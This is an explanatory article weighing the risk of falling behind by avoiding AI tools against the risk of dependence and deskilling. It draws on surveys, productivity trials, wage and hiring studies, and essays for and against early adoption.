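# Whether to use or avoid AI tools: the risk of falling behind and the risk of dependence

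## The choice and the people who face it

AI tools are chatbots, writing and coding assistants, and agents, all built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce text. Agents use these models to carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by browsing websites or editing files. Since the launch of ChatGPT brought AI tools to the general public at the end of 2022, people have had to decide whether to use them at work, in study and at home, for which tasks, and how much. People who avoid the tools may fall behind those who don't, but using them may lead to dependence.

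Jackie Adams (a pseudonym), a digital marketer in the BBC's *The people refusing to use AI*, at first avoided AI, partly because of the energy and land data centres use and partly because using it seemed lazy to her. Then her three colleagues began using it for copywriting and generating ideas. About six months later she had to cut her budget, and she started using it too. She had also been reading job descriptions that asked for AI experience, and decided that without it she would "get left behind". She now uses AI to refine copy and edit photos and no longer considers it lazy, though its spread still makes her despondent.

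### From abstention to delegation

Arguments about AI often treat use as a yes-or-no matter. In practice people settle at many points along a range.

Abstention, at one end, means choosing not to use AI tools, either at all or in a whole area of life such as schoolwork. Sabine Zetteler, who runs a London communications agency with around ten staff, doesn't use AI at all, and told the BBC that she does not measure success by profit margins. Others avoid AI in only one area. Elias Gondwana, a biology student in Melbourne who appears in The Washington Post's *The people who refuse to use AI*, finds it odd to go to university and then skip "the most interesting parts of learning something".

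Selective use means using AI for some tasks and deliberately not for others. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) describes two American workers who do this for different reasons. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own presentation slides, because she spent time learning how and sees no need for help. Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana, uses ChatGPT to help draft diplomatic letters and emails but draws the line at legal research, having tried AI for it and found that even the tools made for lawyers invent things.

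Routine users go further and turn to the tool by default whenever it might help. At the far end, people delegate whole tasks and see only the result. The journalist Rebecca Heilweil describes a mild form of delegation in *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution*. She has language models look for news on subjects that interest her, then reviews what they find. Delegation is still less common at work than routine use. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in a 2026 Gallup survey, 51% of American employees who use AI used it for writing and editing, and 16% used it to automate a process.

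Surveys mostly count how often people use AI, which is a poor guide to where they stand on this range. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 24% of US adults use chatbots daily and another 25% less often. But someone who has a chatbot write a whole report once a month is more relevant to the worry about dependence than someone who asks it ten trivial questions a day and writes every report alone.

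### AI that comes with the product

Adams can close a chatbot, but she has less control over the AI summaries that now appear above her search results and emails. She asked the BBC's reporter, "How do I turn all that off?"

Someone who wants to avoid AI in online search often can't, or can't do so completely. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, describes these summaries as a core feature of its search engine that users cannot turn off, though they can choose a "Web" filter after each search. In October 2026, Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, could still offer only two workarounds. But an academic's commentary published by CNA the next month, *I don’t want AI in my online search* (2026), says it is technically possible to disable AI answers on the results page. Some people change search engines instead.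 A Chicago software engineer told The Washington Post that he prefers DuckDuckGo, in part because its AI features are easier to turn off.

Pew Research Center found that 60% of US adults say they read AI summaries in search results, while 49% ever use a chatbot. Even if every chatbot user reads the summaries, at least 11% of adults read them but never use a chatbot, which is about one in five non-users. The true share is probably higher. AI is also built into household goods, and 35% of adults have a smart speaker and 18% have a doorbell with AI features.

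The dispute over office software has reached regulators. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, took the company to court, alleging that it told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, and did not disclose a third option (ACCC, *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*). In July 2026, Britain's competition authority was reported to have opened a similar investigation into whether Microsoft obscured a cheaper "Classic" plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

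Employers make some of these decisions too. The Chicago engineer's company has an AI system review every change to its code, regardless of what he thinks of the reviews. He described one of them as completely wrong. Heilweil concludes that most people will not be able to opt out, because their bosses, the companies they buy from and the platforms they rely on will decide for them.

That is hard to dispute as a claim about exposure, but it matters less for skill. A reader can scroll past a summary, and glancing at one is very different from having a chatbot write an essay. A sensible definition of abstention is therefore not handing one's own work to AI tools, rather than avoiding all contact with AI. Most people still have some control over whether they hand over their work.

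### The two arguments

According to the skill-gap argument, people who avoid AI will fall behind people who use it, in ability, pay or job prospects. Users get more done now, and with practice they also get better at choosing suitable tasks for AI, instructing it and catching its mistakes. People who start later therefore need time to catch up and miss opportunities in the meantime.

The case for caution is that people build and keep mental skills by using them. Someone who hands mental work to AI may never develop a skill, may lose one they had, or may get worse at judging whether an answer is good.

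### What can happen to a skill

The case for caution treats several things that can happen separately as one. Map apps, which most people have used, help to distinguish them. Amanda Hanna-McLeer, a documentary maker, also had these apps in mind when she complained to Heilweil that people no longer know how to get to work on their own.

Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to something outside one's head, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI tool. Drivers do it when they let an app choose the route, and shoppers do it when they use a list. The term applies whether or not the offloading causes harm.

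Deskilling is the decline of a skill a person already had, because they practise it less. For example, a driver who used to cross the city from memory might follow spoken directions for some years and then take wrong turns without them.

A person fails to form a skill when AI does the work that would have taught it. A newcomer who follows a navigation app from the first day may live in a city for years and never learn its streets. This is harder to notice than deskilling, the loss of a skill one already had, because the newcomer has no memory of having been better. Workers in several industries told The Washington Post they fear that junior colleagues who lean on AI may never master the job well enough to become seniors who can train others.

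Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with a tool, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it once the tool is gone. A newcomer to a city who navigates by phone can arrive as promptly as a taxi driver with thirty years' experience, but if the battery dies, only the driver can still find the way. A person's assisted performance can rise while their unassisted performance falls, so anyone who measures only assisted performance will miss the decline.

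How much that gap matters depends partly on how often the tool will be unavailable and whether the person needs the underlying skill to use it well. Bloch suspects that lawyers do need the skill. She told O'Brien and Sanders that lawyers who were already bad at finding relevant cases will be bad at using AI too, and that judges will sanction them for false citations.

### What trials and surveys can show

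In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by lot to work with or without the tool, so the two groups start out alike on average and any later difference beyond chance comes from the tool. A survey compares people who chose for themselves whether to use it, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Surveys of workers can't easily show whether AI use causes the benefits that users report. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports for Gallup that employees who use AI describe gains in speed and creativity, but are also more likely to hold quality jobs already. Having a good job may make people more likely to use AI. Kemp found that 45% of employees who use AI for one or two purposes say it has helped their productivity, against 90% of those who use it for seven or more. Wider use may not explain this difference, since Kemp warns that employees who see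 more value in AI may look for more uses, and that some jobs offer more of them.

Trials often report results in standard deviations (SDs). An SD measures how widely scores spread, and it lets researchers compare effects from tests with different scales. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of half an SD moves a person from the middle of the group to above about 69% of it.

### Who stays away, and why

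In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report on a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026, in which 51% said they never use chatbots. The share rose with age, from 34% of adults under 30 to 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 58% of those aged 50 to 64, and 77% of those 65 and over.

The non-users rated five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about what happens to their personal information for 54%, distrust of the chatbots' accuracy for 45%, and not knowing how to use them for 29%. Only 3% said fear of being judged by others was a major reason. Sixty-seven percent thought they were unlikely to start within a year, including 40% who said "not at all" likely, while 5% thought it very or extremely likely.

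Fear of losing a skill was not among the five reasons, so the survey cannot show how many Americans abstain to protect their own abilities, as Gondwana does. It does suggest that the typical non-user has little interest in chatbots, rather than having decided to abstain after weighing dependence against falling behind.

Use in Europe looks similar but falls more steeply with age. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used generative AI in the three months before its 2025 survey. The figure was 64% among those aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. It was 49% among people with a high level of formal education and 22% among those with little or none. Countries ranged from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. The survey had around 330,000 respondents, but Our World in Data (2026) notes that it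 asked specifically about using AI to create content such as text, images, code or video. The European figure is therefore only loosely comparable with Pew's, which covers any use of a chatbot.

The reasons need the same care. Eurostat reports each non-user's main reason. Spain's statistics institute, INE, counted every reason that people gave. Three kinds of reason appear in the American, European and Spanish results alike:

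| Reason for not using AI (% of non-users) | US, a major reason | US, major or minor | EU, main reason only | Spain, any reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interest or no need | 60 | 83 | 64 | 67 |
| Privacy or security | 54 | 79 | 7 | 44 |
| Not knowing how | 29 | 55 | 14 | 43 |

Privacy seems to worry hardly anyone in the EU as a whole, but nearly half of non-users in Spain. Much of that gap must come from how the question was asked, because privacy is a common secondary concern but seldom the deciding one. Lack of interest or need is the top reason however the question is asked. In Spain, a quarter of non-users did not know the tools existed, so they can hardly be said to have made a choice.

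Workers who hold back are a different group, since many of them have access to AI tools. In Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees, half used AI in their job at least a few times a year (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* uses the same survey to compare non-users with occasional users in organizations that make AI available. Among non-users, 46% prefer to keep working as they do now and 43% have concerns about privacy, security or compliance. Occasional users give these reasons nearly as often, at 36% and 38%. The two groups differ more on whether using AI is ethical and whether it is useful. Forty-three percent of non-users are ethically opposed to using it, compared with 25% of occasional users, and 39% don't believe it can help with their work, compared with 22%.

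Some of those doubters may be right about their own jobs. In these organizations, 67% of leaders use AI at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees who don't manage anyone. Kemp points out that leaders do more of the writing, planning and analysis that the tools suit. O'Brien and Sanders add that about a quarter of the non-users have tried AI at work and did not find it helpful.

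## Whether using AI improves a person's work, pay and job prospects

In May 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, gave one of the best-known versions of the skill-gap argument. In the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), the transcript of an onstage interview, he tells the audience "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI", not to AI itself. PC Gamer quotes a stronger version, in which he calls this the one thing "we know for certain". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won't lose your job to AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he was still making the claim in April 2026. Nvidia profits when more people use AI, though that doesn't make Huang wrong.

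In *Embrace AI or Be Left Behind*, the AI researcher Brando Miranda (2026) argues that a researcher who drafts, reviews and checks work with AI will produce more and catch more errors than one who doesn't, and that the gap "compounds". Miranda's advice to every student who asks is therefore to use AI for research.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI raises what its users can do.
2. Employers reward the difference, through pay, promotion or job offers.
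3. Skill in using AI takes time to build.
4. People who start late cannot catch up.

The case for starting now holds only if all four claims are true. Suppose AI makes people more productive and employers pay for it, but anyone can learn to use it in a month. Abstainers would then be at a disadvantage while they abstained, but they could start whenever that disadvantage became too great. Huang himself gives some reason to doubt that the skill is slow to build, since in the same answer he calls AI "one of the easiest to use technologies in history". Productivity and pay come first, though, because if abstainers lose nothing there, they have little to catch up on.

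### What the early experiments found

Much of the evidence that AI makes people more productive comes from studies of tools from 2022 to 2024. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Productivity rose by 14–15% on average and by 34% among novices, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The same paper reports that an experiment on professional writing by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found large time savings, mostly among the less skilled writers. A likely reason is that the tools supply knowledge that experienced people already have.

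Programmers have taken part in more of these experiments than anyone else. Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a small web server and let some of them use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that at the time completed code as they typed. Those with Copilot finished about 56% faster. But this was a small, self-contained exercise, while most programming jobs involve changing large bodies of code that others wrote.

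In later trials inside companies, Kevin Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm, some of whom were randomly given Copilot. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks on average. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain came mostly from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no speed-up. The gain also varied by employer. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that the weekly number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

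These results support the claim that AI raises what people can do, but they complicate the skill-gap argument. If novices gain most, the tools narrow the gap between beginners and experts, and experienced people lose less than beginners by avoiding them. Beginners also have the most left to learn, so they may have the strongest reason to be cautious about AI even though they have the strongest reason to use it at work.

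### Slower in early 2025, probably faster since

The result that most conflicts with the claim comes from a trial by METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The trial ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so the data fit anything from a trivial slowdown to a severe one.

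On average, the developers believed AI had sped them up, and they misjudged its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

The 19% figure describes experts who knew their code intimately and used the tools of early 2025, though people still cite it as if it described AI in general. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes a speed-up.

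METR thinks even these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, in case they were randomly assigned to be done without it. If many people do that, the trial leaves out the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and the average comes out too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the rules. It concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

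The finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up has stayed relevant longer than the finding that AI slowed them down, because most people who say AI helps them are relying on their own impression. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was three times faster, but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable, depending on the wording. Speed can easily increase more than value does. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, even though the project didn't much need one.

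Even the lower figures may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

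Records of what people did with AI are harder to exaggerate, but they can also overstate the benefit. METR (2026) used transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff saved in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they gave the agent. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper bound because people give the agent tasks that suit it and still do the rest of their job themselves.

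### How much reaches the finished product

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because someone who appears not to use AI today may be using it privately.

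Autocomplete tools raised coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. These larger gains are one reason to treat the Copilot experiments as outdated. Less active developers again gained most.

But the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases (versions published for people to use). Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which people still have to review, combine and release the code, and the time this takes limits how much they can finish. They put the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how well one can replace the other, and 0 would mean not at all.

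A simplified case shows how tight that limit is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort on everything after it, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

Output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Someone who uses AI to write twice as much but finishes only a fifth more work is therefore not necessarily using the tool badly.

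Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues found that four large app marketplaces had more new apps since mid-2025, but that people's use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of them.

Because this study was not a randomized trial, its results could reflect developers adopting a new tool just as a busy period begins. To test for this, the researchers ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI and checked that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. A 30% increase in releases would still be a large benefit for most people. LeadDev reports that a University of Chicago study of Cursor, another coding agent, also found much higher output across 1,000 organizations, with no decline in quality on the measures it tracked.

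Research doesn't give a single figure for how much AI improves productivity. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. They concluded that the assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet allow simple conclusions that hold in every context. AI tools have advanced furthest in programming, so an office manager or a nurse shouldn't expect the same gains as a programmer.

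### Where AI makes work worse

AI can also lower the quality of a person's work, and it isn't always obvious beforehand which tasks will suffer. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped management consultants with some tasks and hurt their work on others, and described its abilities as a "jagged frontier". Bloch, the lawyer who won't use AI for legal research, had found for herself that it handles that task poorly.

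A person working with an AI tool doesn't always get a better result than the person or the tool would alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) draws on a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 106 experiments, and reports that the combination often does worse than the stronger of the two. It describes accepting the AI's answer without checking it as the main way such teams fail. Most of the experiments used older and simpler systems than today's chatbots, so the size of the effect may be different now. The underlying problem remains, because a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones will benefit from some and be harmed by others.

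So AI makes many people more capable, especially beginners and in programming, though by less than they tend to believe. For the skill-gap argument to hold, employers must also notice the improvement and pay for it.

### Whether users earn more

To judge whether using AI raises pay, researchers need to check whether the pay gap between users and non-users widened after users got the tools. Comparing the two groups' pay at a single point isn't enough. Gallup's surveys suggest that people who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already, and productive firms encourage its use more often.

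Suppose an accountant who uses a chatbot earned $52,000 before ChatGPT came out and $55,000 two years later, while a colleague who doesn't use one went from $47,000 to $50,000. The user earned $5,000 more both before and after, so the estimated effect of using the chatbot is zero. Economists call this method of subtracting the earlier gap from the later one difference-in-differences. It works if the two people's pay would have grown by the same amount without AI.

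For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect early, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. With help from Statistics Denmark, the researchers linked each worker's answers to official records of that worker's monthly earnings and hours.

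Two years after ChatGPT's launch, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours worked. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%, which would be $1,000 a year for someone earning $50,000. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily, those who reported large productivity gains, and those whose employers encouraged use and invested in it. None of the 11 occupations studied showed a significant effect.

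Ambitious people may be more likely to try a new tool, and their pay might have risen faster anyway. That would make AI look better than it is, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no gain in pay. They also repeated the analysis using only differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which individual workers don't choose. Within an occupation, the firm characteristics they could observe explained 1.3% of the variation in whether employers encouraged chatbots, so the workplaces were fairly comparable.

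The small amount of time that workers saved is part of the explanation. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the research, found an average saving of 3%, little of which reached wages. Even if employers had passed on all of it, few people would have noticed the raise. Most users (85%) spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks for the same employer. Employers also have little reason to pay extra for a skill that other applicants can easily offer.

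People who took up chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation since, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, though the movers were too few to change the average. AI may have helped them do jobs they couldn't have done before. But people often change jobs because they are offered more money, so much of the difference could have arisen without AI.

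Comparing users with non-users can't detect changes that affect both groups equally, such as a general fall in wages. This hardly matters here, because the skill-gap argument is about the difference between the groups. A bigger limitation is that the Danish pay records end in December 2024, before agents became common in programming, and pay can take years to adjust to a new technology. The study is much better evidence of what had happened by then than anyone's impression, and it counts against the claim that employers were already rewarding AI use, but it can't show whether they do in late 2026.

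### What employers ask for when they hire

Average pay among people with jobs can stay the same even if others lose their jobs or never get one. Adams, the marketer who stopped avoiding AI, was worried partly because employers were asking for AI experience in job descriptions.

Older research seemed to support her claim. Around 2021, several studies found that employees with AI skills earned substantially more than those without them. But in those studies, "AI skills" largely meant expertise such as machine learning, which is building systems that learn from data. People with that expertise tend to be highly trained programmers and engineers who would earn well anyway, so their salaries are poor evidence of what an office worker gains by learning to use a chatbot.

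Danilov, Firpo and Niemann (2025), in *Do AI skills improve employment chances?*, sent résumés to 1,185 entry-level job advertisements in the UK. To separate the effect of AI skills from that of the person who has them, they randomly chose which résumés mentioned the skills and kept everything else about the applicant the same. Overall, mentioning AI skills didn't significantly improve the chance of an interview. It appeared to help in marketing and engineering, but the researchers examined six kinds of job separately, which made it more likely that some would show a difference by chance.

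The researchers sent the résumés between March and November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Employers then had no reason to expect a junior accountant to use AI, but many would now. The experiment shows that listing a fashionable skill on a résumé does not necessarily impress employers, but it provides little evidence about how hiring managers would respond in 2026. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, is more relevant. It gives some job applicants a course in AI skills and measures whether they do better in recruitment and at work.

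Employers' policies have changed faster. In Humlum and Vestergaard's 2024 survey, 43% of employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, another 21% allowed it, and about 6% prohibited it. The online-shop company Shopify has gone further and made AI use a basic expectation of its staff. An employee there who doesn't use AI is at risk whether or not it would improve their work, just as a bank employee might be for using it against the bank's rules. LeadDev also mentions a "competence penalty" in the software industry against people who use AI.

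The most reliable evidence of whether an employer rewards AI use is therefore what that employer asks for. An employee whose manager has made AI use a condition of the job can't take comfort from the Danish averages, and a statement by the head of a chip company is no reason for alarm if the manager has never raised the subject.

### What the fall in young people's employment shows

Many people believe the skill-gap argument because of what has happened to young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records for 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by exposure, a score for how much of the work language models could do or help with. Software development and customer service rank high.

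Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The widely quoted 19% compares the two groups. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed occupations had 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young workers. They did not dismiss more, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

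Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first results appeared in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested that explanation by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind by about 18 percentage points, and adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the gap. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cut it to about 9 points. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together cut it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

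Education could be the real explanation, if employers have become less keen to hire graduates in general. It could also be how AI affects hiring, since the tools are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right, and they call their findings descriptive rather than causal. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, cites other studies that found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and the UK, but Statistics Canada found no broad effect of AI on hiring.

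Even if AI caused the whole gap, it wouldn't follow that young workers should use AI to protect themselves. Exposure is scored by occupation, so two 24-year-old accountants have the same score even if one uses a chatbot all day and the other has never opened one. The payroll records don't identify who uses AI, so they can't show whether users kept or found jobs more easily than non-users.

The way the gap arose weakens the inference further. A firm that used to hire ten junior programmers a year might now hire eight because its senior staff get more done with AI. Even if every applicant uses AI, the firm still hires two fewer than before. If only some applicants use it, the firm may prefer them, or it may prefer those who understand code best without help, and the payroll figures would be the same in either case.

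Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ranked occupations by how often people gave Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the kinds of tasks each involves. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where Claude was used most, but it would be as mistaken to conclude that using AI had cost them their jobs as to read the figures as advice to use it.

The researchers did find that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly had AI do tasks for them, but not in those where people mostly worked through tasks with AI. This comparison is again between occupations, so it doesn't give an individual a reason to work through tasks with AI rather than hand them over whole, though there may be other good reasons to do so. A customer-service worker who starts discussing each reply with a chatbot is still in an occupation where the employer can automate replies. The finding is more useful to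 a student choosing a career than to someone deciding how to work in the job they have.

Testing whether using AI protects people requires data on who uses it, which Humlum and Vestergaard had for Denmark. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell there too, but the fall did not come from the firms that had adopted chatbots. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and kept early-career workers at much the same rates as other workplaces. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that such comparisons can also mislead, since firms choose whether to adopt AI, and some may cut hiring because they expect to use it later. The Danish records also end before the American gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

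## Whether people who start later can catch up

Someone who loses no pay by avoiding AI today could still lose out later if skill in using it takes so long to build that early starters stay ahead. Late starters need time to reach the level of people who started earlier, and they may miss opportunities in the meantime. If catching up takes years rather than a few weekends, people may have to start before they know whether AI will be much use to them.

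### Why an early start might compound

Miranda, who advises students to use AI for research, believes that not embracing it is worse than any mistake made along the way. This can be true only if early users gain something that latecomers can't quickly acquire.

People who use AI tools might learn which tasks suit them. On Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, one commenter says that AI helps less the more obscure the work is. Another disagrees. This commenter gave Claude a manual of hundreds of pages for Karel, a robotics language from the 1980s, and says Claude now writes Karel better than they do. A third finds that many models still struggle with obscure requests in the Wolfram programming language. Such differences would be hard to guess in advance, so people mostly discover them by trying the tools.

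What people learn about AI by using it can also become outdated. One commenter who doubted AI's value for obscure work was relying partly on experience from "several years ago" and admitted that things might have changed. Someone who watched AI fail at a task in 2024 and never tried again may know less about it than a newcomer who tries today. Another commenter, who uses AI daily, suspects that people who wait could even do better, because they won't be attached to ways of working that will be out of date in six months.

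Another argument in the thread is that starting early leaves more working years to use the skill. That is true of any skill, but a year's delay is only a fortieth of a forty-year career.

Late starters can catch up on a skill more easily than they can get a job that someone else already holds. Suppose a firm needs one person to run a new AI-based reporting system and picks the accountant who has been experimenting for a year. A colleague who becomes equally good 18 months later still doesn't get the job, and the accountant is now gaining experience that only the job provides. This is the most plausible way for an early start to give a lasting advantage. But it can't have been common or lucrative among the Danish workers Humlum and Vestergaard studied, because chatbot users earned no measurable premium after two years.

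### Do experienced users succeed because of their experience?

In *Learning curves*, the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations from one week in February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users had a 10% higher success rate, a difference of about 5 percentage points.

Some of that difference comes from what people ask for. AI research and revising manuscripts were among the tasks with the most experienced users, while newer users more often wanted a haiku or a sports score. When the researchers compared only conversations about the same narrow task, the difference shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when they also accounted for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

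Experienced users also went back and forth with Claude more often to improve a result, and less often gave an instruction and left Claude to carry it out. Anthropic had earlier suggested that sophisticated users would hand over more of the work.

Anthropic thinks these users may have learned by doing, in which case the benefits of starting early could be self-reinforcing. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also gives the main reasons to doubt it. Early users chose to start early and may simply be more technical. The sample also leaves out everyone who signed up and then quit.

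A made-up example shows how much quitting could raise the average success rate. A hundred people sign up. Half succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 40%, so the average is 50%. Nobody improves over the next six months, but half of the less successful group quit. The 75 who remain average 53%, a gain of 3 points, which is as large as the difference Anthropic found within the same task. Comparing people who do the same task doesn't solve this problem, because people who get poor results at that task are more likely to leave.

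Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high or too low. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and a client or boss might judge differently. Anthropic also measured experience by the time since people signed up for Claude, which is a poor guide to how much they had practised. Someone who had used ChatGPT for three years and joined Claude in January counted as new, and counting such people as new would make experience look less valuable than it is. A better test would follow the same people from their first week, including those who stop using Claude.

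Even if experience caused the whole difference, that would support only the idea that the skill takes time to build. A newcomer could gain the same few points through six months of use. To show that latecomers can't catch up, researchers would have to find that early starters stay ahead of later starters with as much practice. Anthropic compared success in only two groups, so its figures can't show whether users stop improving after a few weeks or keep improving for years.

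They also don't show what happened to users' other abilities. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage records capture tasks and outputs, but not whether people get better at doing the tasks on their own. A translator who spent those six months working without AI may have improved at translating, and will need that ability to check an AI's translations later.

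### What late starters can skip

Terence Eden argues for waiting in *I'm OK being left behind, thanks* (March 2026), the essay that started the Hacker News discussion. Eden waited to learn Git, a program that tracks changes to code, until it was stable and jobs began to require it. Eden has tried a number of AI tools, found few of them useful so far, and plans to treat them the same way. If they are as good as their enthusiasts say, Eden expects to become productive with them "on a timescale of my choosing not yours" (quoted on frontpage).

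One commenter moved a major project to Git only last year, about two decades after its release, and some colleagues had never used it at work before. But another commenter asks which jobs still don't require AI tools. If employers in Eden's field require them, then under Eden's own rule it is time to start.

Christian Heilmann, who has built web products for many years, has often heard the warning about falling behind. Heilmann did not switch from web development to Flash, move into the virtual world Second Life or bet on cryptocurrency, and says that none of these decisions did any harm. These examples are a good reason to distrust people who announce that everyone must adopt something now, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because most of these technologies faded or never became necessary for most jobs. Ignoring the web itself would have harmed a developer's career. Several of Eden's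 critics make a similar point, saying that AI has already changed how they work, while cryptocurrency and the metaverse never did.

*You are not left behind*, an essay by Friedrichsen, explains why latecomers often have less to learn. Personal computers running DOS, the system most of them used before Windows, had to fit programs into 640 kilobytes of memory, so users learned elaborate ways to free up space. Windows later managed memory for them, and people who bought their first computer after that never needed to know about the limit. Database programmers likewise added hints to their queries to keep the software from choosing a slow way to answer them, until the software improved. Friedrichsen thinks the same has already happened to "prompt engineering", the craft of wording requests to a language model, though companies were paying high salaries for it two years earlier. Friedrichsen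 predicts that most of what AI experts know today will be worthless in a year or so.

A second Economic Index report from Anthropic (2026), published in June, suggests that working habits can change quickly. When people produced a blog post or article in an ordinary chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. The figures don't show which posts were better. But going back and forth was the habit that set experienced users apart in March, and people who had perfected it would need it less in a tool that does more between instructions.

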